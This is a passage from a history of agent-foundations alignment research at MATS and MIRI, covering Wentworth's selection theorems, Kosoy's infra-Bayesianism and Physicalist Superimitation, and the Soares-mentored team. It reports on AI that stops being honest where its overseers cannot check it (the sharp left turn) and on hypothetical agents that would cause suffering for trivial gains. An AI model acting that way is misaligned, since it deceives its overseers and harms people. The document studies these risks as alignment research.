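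The best-known results on Wentworth's list, the coherence theorems, have similar limits. Roughly, they say that if an agent's choices among bets can't be represented as maximising expected utility, some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. But as Wentworth noted in *Selection Theorems*, this is not directly about selection, so one has to add the assumption that the selection process can find the better strategy. The theorems also tend to assume something like money and an agent with no internal state that affects its preferences. Wentworth thought these assumptions were why the theorems fail for humans.

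Wentworth tried to relax the assumption about internal state, using the example of financial markets. A market can behave like a committee whose members each have a veto. Suppose an outsider offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although each would be $2 better off if they accepted both. Wentworth had argued from such cases that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. Soares replied that sufficiently capable traders would take both deals and settle up privately, or sign a contract before they knew whom each deal would favour. According to Soares, Wentworth changed his mind during their conversation.

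The "Gooder Regulator" theorem is more informative about an agent's internal structure. It applies to an agent that observes its surroundings, stores a compressed record, and only later learns which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest record that allows the best performance is equivalent to the probabilities of the possible states of the world, given what the agent observed. But the theorem assumes that the agent has a separate record, so to apply it to a neural network, researchers would first have to find the part that serves as one.

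Wentworth expected that good enough selection theorems would solve most of the hardest parts of alignment, because researchers would know what to look for inside a network and what form human values take. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had criticised some uses of coherence theorems, thought the program plausible but was more excited about studying particular ways advanced AI might develop. A later reviewer liked the idea but had seen little research on it since. More recently, theorists have tried to prove that an agent must keep predictive information about its environment to do well at a broad enough range of tasks, which they present as a selection argument in Wentworth's sense.

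### How Wentworth trained scholars

Wentworth treated the summer 2022 cohort as a test of his ideas about how to produce researchers. As he explained in *MATS Models* (2022), he put his scholars into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who wrote up the work and helped the others explain themselves. He thought that no more than three people can actively work on the same thing at once, and that hardly anyone is good at all three of theory, experiment and writing.

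Wentworth justified the experimentalist's role in a theory stream by arguing that there are so many possible theories that only a great deal of information can narrow them down, and that the physical world is the best source of it. He also argued that there are too many things to measure, so an experimentalist needs a theory to decide what to measure. He preferred experiments that let a researcher see many features of a system at once to those that answer a single yes-or-no question.

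The distillitator was supposed to ask for examples and repeat ideas back to the theorist, without adding any of their own. Wentworth thought a helpful suggestion could easily replace an early intuition with a different idea. In his conjecture workshop, one person might start with a story about planning a party for ten people. All the invitations have to give the same time and place, or the party won't happen. The general claim is that a system's actions have to be consistent with one another to steer part of the world into a small set of states. While the first person tries to turn this into mathematics, the partner keeps demanding concrete examples, a role in which Wentworth says almost nobody is annoying enough.

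In another exercise, about 15 people built a "game tree" of alignment by listing proposals, ways each could fail, ways to fix those failures, and so on. Wentworth wanted newcomers to notice the recurring problems, because he thought most newcomers wasted years on dead ends. He enjoyed the resulting document, though many participants found it unmanageable.

Wentworth ran a six-week online course for the winter cohort. RohanS, a participant, described it day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022). The group met four days a week, usually for about an hour. One early exercise was to write a program for an imaginary computer that could run any program instantly. The program might, for example, find a bacterium's goals from a physical description. Because computing power was unlimited, any part the participants couldn't write was a conceptual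 problem. In theory week they tried to define an agent's boundary mathematically, starting from a post by Andrew Critch, who also mentored that winter.

RohanS found the course very good overall and particularly liked the exercise on boundaries. Experiment week went less well. Participants had to train a small image classifier and analyse how its error changed as they varied its parameters, and RohanS and some others didn't get far. Wentworth said many exercises had needed more time. He also thought he had run the conjecture workshop badly, because many people defined a concept but never made a claim about it. He recorded lectures on applied linear algebra that covered what people had struggled with in experiment week, but too late for that cohort.

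The summer's training had lasted three weeks, but Wentworth thought it would take more like a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. They would need a lot more technical knowledge, as well as practice on famously hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. He didn't know whether the workshops had any lasting effect, though people told him they were valuable.

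### His scholars and his departure

Thomas Larsen is the best-documented of Wentworth's scholars. He joined the stream in summer 2022 and moved to Soares's the following winter. While in the programme he wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety, then continued his research at MIRI. He left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In a testimonial published by MATS, he estimated that he had learned more than three times as fast as he would have alone. He would otherwise have studied infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that plan for the worst of several probability distributions, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about what was important.

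MATS published the testimonial to show what the program can do, so it is probably one of the more favourable accounts. Larsen credits MATS with his understanding of the alignment problem as a whole and doesn't mention any result about abstractions or selection. The public record of the stream has much more about how Wentworth taught than about theorems his scholars proved. RohanS's main output from the training was the description of the course, and several participants shared their game trees. This is roughly what one would expect if Wentworth was right that the training was too short.

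Wentworth stopped mentoring in the second half of 2023. MATS had announced him as a mentor for that summer, and MATS's *Summer 2023* lists agent foundations among the cohort's research areas. This is consistent with his stream having run, but the listing could also be explained by Vivek Hebbar, who was on the same roster. By November, Wentworth was not on the final list of mentors in *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*.

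It isn't clear why Wentworth left MATS. He may have chosen to leave, since he believed that training a researcher took far longer than MATS allowed, and he still had the finite theory to work out. MATS may also have preferred other mentors. He published a harsh postmortem of the alignment field in December 2024, but that was a year after he left, so it shouldn't be used to explain the decision.

### Natural abstractions after MATS

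Wentworth continued the research with David Lorell on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the subject full-time. It names Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, among others.

Other people have produced some of the recent theory. Eisenstat has developed condensation, a separate mathematical theory of concepts. He also worked with Scott Garrabrant, Lang and others on factored space models, which can handle the same system at several levels of detail and are an alternative to the usual causal diagrams. Lang had earlier criticised Wentworth's mathematics, and factored space models take a different approach to some of the same questions.

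One of the 2023 critique's three authors later wrote that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than before. The critique was partly meant for junior researchers, many of whom were excited about Wentworth's work and, the author felt, too optimistic about its progress. Some agent theorists still read Wentworth's writing on methods. For example, a March 2026 post on the philosophy of science for agent foundations links to his account of the three-person teams.

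## Learning-theoretic agency: Vanessa Kosoy's stream

Vanessa Kosoy first appeared on MATS's roster in winter 2022–23, one cohort after John Wentworth. She wanted to know what an agent with limited computing power can learn about its world and how well it can then act, while Wentworth looked for the structure that selection tends to produce in agents. Before she began working on AI risk in her free time, Kosoy had earned a degree in mathematics and worked for many years in software, mostly on computer vision.

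Kosoy's research program, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to develop a general mathematical theory of such agents. It draws mainly on computational learning theory, the study of how much data and computation a learner needs.

### Why Kosoy wants a theory

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) compares the theory's role to that of proofs in cryptography. A proof that an AI design is aligned would hold only within a mathematical model, but people would then know which assumptions to check. They would still have to check them, since a provably secure system doesn't protect someone whose password is their birthday. She also argues that experiments alone are a poor guide to AI systems of a new design or scale, because without a theory it is hard to tell how far the results carry over.

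Kosoy's most general argument is a dilemma about any aspect of agency that researchers don't understand. An AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, badly aligned AI. An AI with it is probably misaligned, because human values are a small target and an effect nobody accounted for is likely to make the designers miss.

The dilemma assumes that people need an AI that can defend them through its own long-term planning. Researchers in oversight and control aim for less, and a weaker system might be enough for that. Kosoy also compares her theory to thermodynamics, which makes engines easier to reason about, but engineers built working steam engines before the theory existed. Those engineers could recover from some explosions, whereas Kosoy, like MIRI, doubts that people can safely learn to align a highly capable agent by trial and error.

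A theory on this scale also takes time. Kosoy told Will Petillo in an interview that she thought dangerous AI was still several decades away, and that theory would be the best use of any extra time gained through regulation. By then MIRI had turned to policy because it expected dangerous AI much sooner. Someone who shares MIRI's expectation could accept all of Kosoy's other arguments and still not join her.

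### Regret

Learning theorists often measure a learner by its regret, which is how much less it earns than the best policy for the environment it is actually in. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. If V(π, e) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment e over T steps, then

regret(π, e) = max V(π′, e) − V(π, e),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A regret bound is a guarantee that regret stays below some figure in every environment on the learner's list of hypotheses. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and one can say that the learner has learned its environment.

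For example, suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of plays and another on 40%, and the player doesn't know which is which. The best policy earns an average of $600 over 1,000 plays. A player who tries each machine 100 times, then sticks with whichever paid more, loses an average of $20 by testing the worse one. The chance of then choosing the wrong machine is only about 0.2%, so the regret is a little over $20, or two cents per play, whichever machine is better.

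Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives some prior probability to every computable environment, and more to those that a short program can generate. It updates on what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. By definition, it does as well as possible on average over its prior. But no real machine could run it, and a good average doesn't guarantee a good result in any particular environment. Kosoy wants guarantees for particular environments because an agent only ever lives in one world. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can also design rockets, which she sees as a hint that such guarantees exist.

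Kosoy uses a password game to show that the obvious bound based on how complicated the environment is to describe fails. Suppose the agent earns a reward only after typing the right 20 binary digits, and has to start again after each wrong attempt. The password adds only 20 bits to the description of the game. An agent that knew it would need 20 steps, but one that doesn't needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or more than ten million steps. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random information, which no learner could infer, and asking for fast learning only of the environment's structure.

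### Irreversible mistakes

Regret bounds also fail if the agent can make a mistake that it can't undo, which Kosoy calls a trap. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. In one environment, door A leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and door B leads to nothing forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Over T steps, an agent that picks A with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. One of these is at least T/2, so no agent can do well in both.

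Most of the theory avoids this by assuming the agent can always return to an earlier state. Kosoy points out that this is false in a world with cliffs. Without the assumption, even approximating the policy with the best average result is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in general. This holds even when the agent has only a few simple hypotheses.

She has several ideas for dealing with traps, though they are less developed than her work on other problems. An agent might start from actions its designers know are safe and use what it learns from them to discover other safe actions. It could then aim to do as well as the best policy it can reach this way. Another idea is to let the agent run programs and learn from their outputs. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so the agent could experiment freely with programs and use the results to plan more carefully in the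 outside world.

### Environments outside the agent's hypotheses

The problem Kosoy has done most to solve is nonrealizability, which arises when the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Ordinary regret bounds don't cover this case, and a real agent will nearly always be in it because the world is too big for the agent to simulate. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb (2025) makes the related point that no agent can include every possible environment in its prior.

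Other agents make this worse. If Alice and Bob predict each other by simulation, Alice has to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end, so neither can have an exact model of the other among their hypotheses. One earlier solution gave all the agents access to the same hypothetical oracle, but this only works if somebody coordinates their designs in advance.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, without specifying which of them is right, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might happen. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said the idea came from imprecise probability, which until then had mostly interested decision theorists and economists.

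For a set of distributions C and a utility function U, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

min E[U | μ, π],

where the minimum is over all distributions μ in C. In other words, it picks the policy with the best worst case.

Suppose the chance of drawing a red ball is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on red is worth 0.2 in the worst case, so the agent prefers a sure 0.3. A Bayesian whose average estimate is 0.4 would take the bet.

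A bet that pays 1 if the ball is not red is worth 0.4 in the worst case. Someone who holds both bets is certain to receive 1, although the separate worst cases add up to only 0.6. Ordinary expected values would add up to 1. The agent can also hedge by flipping a fair coin to decide which bet to take. Its chance of winning is then 0.5 whatever the mix of balls, provided that the mix doesn't depend on the coin. This is better than the sure 0.3 and the worst case of either bet alone.

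An agent following this rule doesn't have to assume the worst about everything, because it can have many hypotheses, each a set of distributions, and give them prior weights as a Bayesian would. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the chance of red is between 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the chance could be anything. The bet on red is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, so the agent takes it over the sure 0.3. As the agent collects evidence, the weights change, and it continues to assume the worst only about what its remaining hypotheses leave open.

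This makes it possible to learn part of a world that is too complicated to learn in full. Imagine a light that is always red on even-numbered rounds, and on odd-numbered rounds is red or green according to some process that the agent can't model. The agent earns 1 for each correct guess. A Bayesian whose hypotheses all specify every round might have no true hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian can have the hypothesis "red on even rounds, anything on odd ones", which is true. A policy that guesses red on even rounds and flips a coin on odd ones earns 0.75 per round on average, as long as the light's color doesn't depend on the coin flip. Infra-Bayesian regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best average reward that a true hypothesis guarantees, which is 0.75 here. This is a weaker standard than ordinary regret, because a better-informed agent could earn up to 1 if the odd rounds have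 a pattern, but a learner can meet it without having the exact truth among its hypotheses.

The agent also needs a rule for updating, and the obvious one, updating each distribution separately, can make it abandon a better plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player draws a ball and wins at once if it is yellow. Otherwise, the player is told only that it isn't yellow and has to bet on red or black. Beforehand, the plan to bet on black is better, because it wins with any of the 60 black or yellow balls, a chance of two-thirds. The plan to bet on red could win with as few as 30 of the 90. But once the player hears that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution separately, the chance of black might be zero, while the chance of red is at least one-third, so the player switches to red.

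Kosoy and Appel's update avoids such reversals by tracking what the agent would have earned if things had gone differently, in this case if the ball had been yellow. Kosoy says the update is equivalent to a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical language. The agent updates infradistributions, which generalise sets of probability distributions.

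### From the theory to alignment

Even a perfect learner could have the wrong goal. To address this, Kosoy proposes Physicalist Superimitation (formerly PreDCA), a design for an AI that would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. It depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of infra-Bayesianism in which the agent describes the universe from the outside.

AIXI describes the universe from its own point of view. It prefers simple hypotheses, but it measures simplicity by how easily a program can generate its observations. Physicists prefer simple equations for particles or fields, and the same physics would be far more complicated if written as a theory of the colours falling on one person's retina. AIXI's goals are also about its own observations, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. Two agents with different senses can't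 easily have the same goal if each defines it by what it observes.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent has beliefs about which computations the universe is running, and its utility function is about those computations. This makes a person's thoughts something in the world that an AI could recognise and care about, regardless of what the AI or the person observes. The goal also still applies when the AI learns new physics, because learning it doesn't change which computations are running. An AI that cared about "people" in a crude model of the world, by contrast, might lose track of them on learning that everything is made of atoms.

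PreDCA stood for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI would look for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from running, such as the programmer who switched it on. It would then work out which precursor is its user, infer the user's utility function from their behaviour, and try to maximise it.

Inferring a utility function is difficult because any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving exactly that way. Stuart Armstrong, a MATS mentor that winter, and Sören Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone therefore can't reveal what someone wants. Kosoy thinks simplicity can decide between the goals that fit. "Win at chess" is a short description of a goal, and hardly anyone who moved at random would achieve it. "Play precisely these forty moves" fits the same game, but the description has to include every move. On her account, behaviour is evidence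 for a goal when it achieves the goal much better than chance, relative to how complicated the goal is.

### The stream and its scholars

Kosoy wanted scholars who could already do mathematical research. According to MATS's description of her stream, *Agent Foundations*, the ideal candidate had proved difficult original theorems, turned vague ideas into rigorous problems, and written mathematics in an academic style. They also knew the theory of computation, probability theory, topology and functional analysis. Applicants had to solve a set of mathematical problems. Wentworth, by contrast, had built training exercises for people still learning to do research.

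Scholars met Kosoy as a group for one hour a week by video. Between calls they could write to her on Slack, where she usually answered within a day or two, and she commented on drafts in detail. This was less contact than the one to two hours a week with a mentor that SERI had led that winter's applicants to expect, though it might suit people who can work on a theorem alone.

Kosoy also thought her agenda could benefit from more people. Nate Soares had argued that adding researchers to an alignment program doesn't help much. She replied that hers had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. Her 2023 overview lists 18 main directions, most with several smaller ones. If she was right, her agenda was unusually well suited to a fellowship.

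But it took a long time to learn enough to work on those problems. The original posts on infra-Bayesianism are long and technical, and *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) now has a note advising newcomers to start elsewhere, partly because the notation is obsolete. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, includes at least seven introductions published between 2021 and 2023. Thomas Larsen wrote one of them shortly before he joined Wentworth's stream.

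Much of what Kosoy's scholars published was explanation or criticism. Martín Soto's explanation of PreDCA came out in the first week of the winter training, a day before the critique. A participant who writes as Yegreg posted work on quantum logic from a MATS research sprint in February 2023.

David Matolcsi, a pure mathematician by training, spent three and a half months in the stream and wrote more about it than anyone else. He published two posts on 28 February 2023, four days after the research phase was due to end. One compared the guarantees of infra-Bayesianism with those of classical learning theory, and the other was "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism". In April he added a non-technical introduction and a longer version of one of his objections. Wentworth had offered a $1,480 prize for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. No entry did quite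 what he had asked, but he awarded 75% of the prize to Matolcsi's introduction, which he thought was the best conceptual explanation he had seen.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023), also from MATS, is closer to the original mathematics that Kosoy had hoped for. It develops her idea for a logic that uses infradistributions in place of ordinary sets. Some of the maps that the logic needs were not continuous, and the scholars tried several mathematical settings but found none in which they were. That negative result is useful, and normal for a few months of work on a hard problem.

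The strongest later results seem to have come from outside the stream and have no clear connection to MATS. Kosoy published a paper on infra-Bayesian bandits, a generalisation of the slot machine problem, in May 2024. A paper in April 2025 extended the theory to a wider class of decision problems. Gelb spent much of 2025 writing a new introduction with full proofs, and in December published a formal treatment of problems in which someone predicts the agent's choices.

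### Matolcsi's review and Kosoy's replies

Matolcsi chose the stream because it was closest to his expertise. In his review he called this a poor way to pick a research topic and said he had met other mathematicians doing the same. Larsen was drawn to infra-Bayesianism for a similar reason. Matolcsi did not think Kosoy had picked her topic this way. He believed she would have switched to programming or philosophy if she thought it more useful.

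Matolcsi accepted part of the case for studying ideal agents. Nobody can predict a chess grandmaster's moves from his neurons, but one can prove that a perfect player avoids a well-known four-move checkmate, and then expect the grandmaster to avoid it too. He doubted that the first dangerous AI would be close enough to any ideal for this to help. He compared it to Napoleon, who had goals and changed his mind on new evidence. A better theory of the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would not have helped the British predict Napoleon's movements or a teacher raise him to be peaceful.

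Kosoy has two possible ways round this. People might build powerful AI on principles they understand, or a future theory of deep learning might show how trained networks approximate ideal agents. Matolcsi thought that deep learning would probably produce dangerous AI before anyone managed to build it on understood principles, and that a successful theory of deep learning would look very different from a theory of ideal agents. He may be right about both, but the Napoleon example doesn't settle it, because AI developers have at least some choice in how an AI's mind works, whereas Napoleon's contemporaries couldn't choose how his did.

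Matolcsi's other main complaint was that there were few results. He had expected the pages of formulas to solve a large part of the problems they began with, but he found mostly definitions and conjectures, and hardly any useful property proved for infra-Bayesian agents that couldn't also be proved for AIXI. He didn't blame Kosoy, since essentially two people had worked on hard problems for a few years. But he concluded that newcomers had little reason, apart from Kosoy's own judgement, to prefer her framework to one of their own, and advised them to try the problems themselves before reading hers. By his account, Kosoy agreed that there was no strong evidence yet that infra-Bayesianism would be especially fruitful, though she thought it the best approach available. The 2024 and 2025 papers partly answer the complaint, because they contain the kind of regret bounds he had found missing.

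He made an exception for Newcomb's problem, which he thought the theory handled well. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing $1,000. The original infra-Bayesian treatment assigns infinite utility to any case in which the prediction is wrong, so that case can never be the worst one and the agent ignores it. One commenter objected that this was a roundabout way to delete the inconvenient cases by hand. Kosoy replied that a newer version didn't need the infinite utility, and that the commenter had overlooked learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner that repeatedly plays arbitrary games of this kind can fail to find the best strategy. An infra-Bayesian learner provably finds it, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. She added that this describes a standard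 for agents to meet, and that she did not yet have an efficient algorithm for the general case.

Matolcsi's most serious objection was to infra-Bayesian physicalism. As Kosoy had formulated it, the agent can't regard any computation as worse than nothing. It would create a hell full of suffering people to get an ice cream, because the ice cream has positive value and the suffering counts as zero. Roughly, this happens because of the worst-case rule. The agent can't rule out that a terrible computation is already running out of sight, so the worst case already includes it, and preventing it here gains nothing.

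Kosoy knew about the problem, and her best answer at the time was that the universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up room that the agent could use for something good. Matolcsi replied that the agent might still put everyone on Earth in labour camps if that helped it colonise space slightly sooner. He said he would rather be killed by an AI that wanted only paperclips than be ruled by one that couldn't conceive of anything worse than non-existence. He called physicalism a failed framework for this reason, and largely ignored Physicalist Superimitation because it would give such an agent control of the world.

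Kosoy later proposed a modification that allows negative values by changing which combinations of running programs count as possible. Theories of this kind are called non-monotonic, and Marcus Ogren published a detailed version in April 2025. Matolcsi's objection was correct for the theory he had studied, but he was too pessimistic in thinking that nobody could remove the flaw without replacing the whole framework.

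The modification doesn't affect Matolcsi's wider worry about an AI that maximises its best guess at human values. If such an AI discovered something strange about the universe, he would want it to tell people and let them decide what to do. Kosoy hopes for mathematical guarantees that cover situations nobody has thought of. She told him that her answers to particular objections might well be wrong, and that working out the mathematics was usually a better way to find out than "lots of philosophical hand-waving".

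MATS linked to the review from its description of the stream, so prospective applicants could read a former scholar's case against joining.

### Cohorts, funding and what came next

The stream certainly ran in winter 2022–23. Its description cites the overview that Kosoy published in April 2023, so MATS must have advertised it again later. That description was still online in May 2024, and the second round was most likely for the winter 2023–24 cohort, by which time most of the program's work was experimental.

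Work on Kosoy's agenda depended on a few organisations that were willing to pay for theory. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid the first winter's stipends, also supported Kosoy. According to Petillo's interview, MIRI began to pay for her research after she had posted some of it on LessWrong, and a later grant from the fund let her work on it full-time. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a nonprofit whose executive board includes Kosoy, also offered a prize for work on the agenda.

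Kosoy has since found other ways to train people. She released video lectures in October 2024, and an online course in learning theory was announced on LessWrong in January 2025. In February 2025, according to a post linked from *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she asked who would be interested in a mentorship program on her agenda. In January 2026 she invited applications to work with her at PIBBSS, a research organisation that runs its own fellowship and recruits from many academic fields.

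## Theory streams that ended or turned to experiments, 2023–2024

By winter 2023–24, only one of the seven agent theorists SERI had announced a year earlier, Vanessa Kosoy, was still mentoring for MATS, according to Rocket and colleagues' list of returning mentors. Those who had left included Nate Soares, Vivek Hebbar and John Wentworth. Jesse Clifton, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, three of the five borderline mentors, returned. But Turner, whose stream had started from a theory of how training shapes values, had turned to experiments on neural networks.

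### From MATS to MIRI

A small team at MIRI, where Soares and Hebbar worked, took on some people MATS had trained. Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa started the team in September 2022. Around January 2023 they brought in James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen from MATS. Larsen seems to have come almost directly from Soares's stream. Jeremy Gillen, who had worked with Larsen on similar topics, joined in May. Kwa and three teammates looked back on the year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue that includes a reply from Soares.

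As Soares remembered it, Hebbar showed him some attempts to think concretely about a problem known as the sharp left turn, then asked him to mentor Hebbar and some friends. Soares was happy to give them money but reluctant to give them much of his time. They settled for about four hours a day with him, one week in every six.

In a sharp left turn, an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not. For example, an AI that learned to be honest with overseers who can check its answers might later become good at planning in areas where nobody can check them, and might not stay honest there. Kwa came to think of the sharp left turn as an observation that this sometimes happens, plus a claim that practical designs for very capable AI will probably meet the conditions for it. MATS also described Hebbar's agenda as research on sharp left turns, so his scholars probably worked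 on the same problem.

At first the team looked for ways a sharp left turn would break existing alignment proposals. Barnett said they had some hope of writing a general account of the problem, comparable to the 2019 paper in which Hubinger and others described trained models that pursue their own goals, but they never wrote it. Over the year they moved on to studying how an idealised agent would think about reaching outcomes. As Barnett understood it, Soares considered this necessary for seeing how alignment proposals fail. Barnett thought the team would have chosen better projects early on if it had known this was the aim.

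### Turning confusion into problems

Soares wanted the team to learn "deconfusion", which means turning a vague puzzle into a well-defined problem. As Kwa described it, a researcher starts with two conflicting intuitions, that something is possible and that it isn't, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. In one exercise, someone drives past a cliff on the way to work and feels they could have swerved off it, but in a deterministic universe they could not have. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could", and he never learned how Soares found conflicts worth resolving.

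Kwa knew of one group that had got further with a similar method. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley started from the fact that people guess each other's preferences quite well in practice, despite the theoretical results against inferring goals from behaviour alone. Kwa, who had heard about the work from Lawrence Chan, said they moved fairly quickly from this conflict to ordinary theory and experiments. Kwa's own team never reached that stage, and he guessed that his team's problem was harder.

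Gillen gave a more encouraging example, in which he wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal meant, which Kosoy also wanted from infra-Bayesian physicalism. He built the agent around a Bayes net, a model of variables and the probabilistic links between them. The agent could replace one part of the net with a more detailed version without changing its goal. Barnett then noticed that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix this, Gillen had to let the agent model its own future planning, which caused further problems.

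Gillen patched only some of these problems, and he didn't think he had found anything new to other researchers. But he came to respect MIRI's older work on how an agent can reason about a more capable successor and how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, because he had run into the reasons for it himself.

In a comment on Rocket and colleagues' retrospective, Ryan Kidd called the research of Hebbar, Gillen, Barnett, Lucassen and Kwa "empirical agent foundations", though it was only loosely empirical. Gillen mostly reasoned about his models on paper, though many were small enough to program. Kwa wanted more concrete problems and spent a few months, on and off, on two of them. One was to get an interpretable system to solve Winograd schemas, sentences where one has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer a style.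 He made little progress, and when he asked Soares for advice, he learned that Soares had never been very excited about either project. Soares replied that he would be doing experiments on a small language model himself if he saw a way to solve alignment through them.

### Why the team made little progress

Gillen called the project a failure "by the standard of actually solving any part of alignment". Kwa and Barnett were disappointed too, but the three disagreed about how much they had gained from it.

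Soares spent four hours a day with the team for one week in six, which averaged more than three hours a week, more than Kosoy spent in calls with her scholars. But the team could work on something for over a month before finding out that Soares saw no promise in it, and Barnett thought they had often lost several months this way. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, which Soares had said would be harder for him.

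The team also found Soares hard to talk to. Kwa said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, so people voiced less disagreement. Gillen thought communication problems had roughly halved the project's speed. He still believed Soares had done a good job given his goals, and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life.

Soares kept most of his detailed ideas about how AI works from the team because he thought those ideas might help people build more capable AI. Members needed his approval to pass on anything he did tell them. Since the point of the project was to absorb his way of thinking, they often couldn't tell which of their own ideas they were free to share, and Kwa said this put them off sharing anything. Gillen considered the rules basically reasonable, but they probably delayed useful criticism. When the team eventually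 talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists for there to be many easy discoveries left.

Kwa noted that, apart from Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, nobody on the team had more than a year and a half of research experience, and for many of them MATS was their only research experience. He concluded that some fields are unforgiving to beginners because it is hard to find a problem that is both tractable and relevant. The team had dropped several directions that were intractable or irrelevant, and he felt they had learned very little from doing so. Wentworth thought it would take about a year to train a researcher like himself, and Kwa now advised anyone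 considering a similar project to get a few years of research experience first. The ten weeks of MATS were too short to provide either the training or the experience.

Kwa also came to doubt that theory had to come before experiments. John von Neumann worked out from first principles that organisms store hereditary information digitally, but other scientists needed X-ray images to discover the structure of DNA. Kwa thought the study of intelligence might be similar, and that even interpretability researchers might do better to collect more data than to theorise about the data they had. A commenter, aysja, defended early theoretical work and changed Kwa's mind about a related argument involving Einstein. The DNA analogy fits interpretability better than agent foundations, because biologists already had DNA to photograph, while agent theorists mostly want to understand AI that nobody has built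 yet.

Kwa next did interpretability research through MATS and then joined METR, according to METR's *Thomas Kwa*. Hebbar said in September 2023 that he was still somewhat excited about a direction he had started in June. Gillen still describes his work as mostly agent foundations.

### Gillen and Barnett's report

In January 2024, two of the team explained why they expected alignment to be so hard. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) consider AI that can do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so people would have to specify the outcome they want, as when someone asks for a cake without giving a recipe. To succeed, the AI would have to work out new steps whenever it met an obstacle.

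Gillen and Barnett conclude that the AI would be approximately consequentialist, meaning that one could describe its behaviour well as choosing actions to bring about an outcome. Let A be the AI's early actions, S the later state of the world, and G whether the AI has achieved its goal. In symbols, their definition of a consequentialist goal is

P(G | S, A) = P(G | S).

The outcome alone determines whether the AI achieved the goal, whereas a rule such as "don't kill" applies to the actions it took along the way.

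Gillen and Barnett then argue that training is unlikely to give such an AI the right goal. Developers train AI on its behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. The AI also has to learn new facts and skills as it does the science, so it will face situations its training didn't cover. The work would take people years, which leaves many opportunities for an irreversible mistake. They believe that alignment research is also science of this kind, so developers couldn't safely leave the problem to AI either.

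Gillen and Barnett claim that safe AI is unlikely with current methods, not that it is impossible, and they think some of their sections probably contain mistakes. One could dispute their step from a hard project to a single goal-directed AI, since a company might divide the project among many AI systems and have people check each one's work. Gillen and Barnett doubt that this could be both safe and much faster than research is today.

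The report contains little of the theory the team had hoped for. Someone who accepts its argument could respond by doing foundational research, as Gillen did, or by trying to stop companies from building such AI, as Barnett did.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, then moved to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares thought the newer research had largely failed. In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He explained that MIRI had lost hope in anyone solving alignment in time. It had also become more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, because policymakers and the public had taken the risk more seriously than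 it expected.

Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate put artificial general intelligence nine years away. Kosoy expected dangerous AI to arrive much later.

At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities, arguing in a note in the announcement that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage and that it should use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks that could support regulation. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

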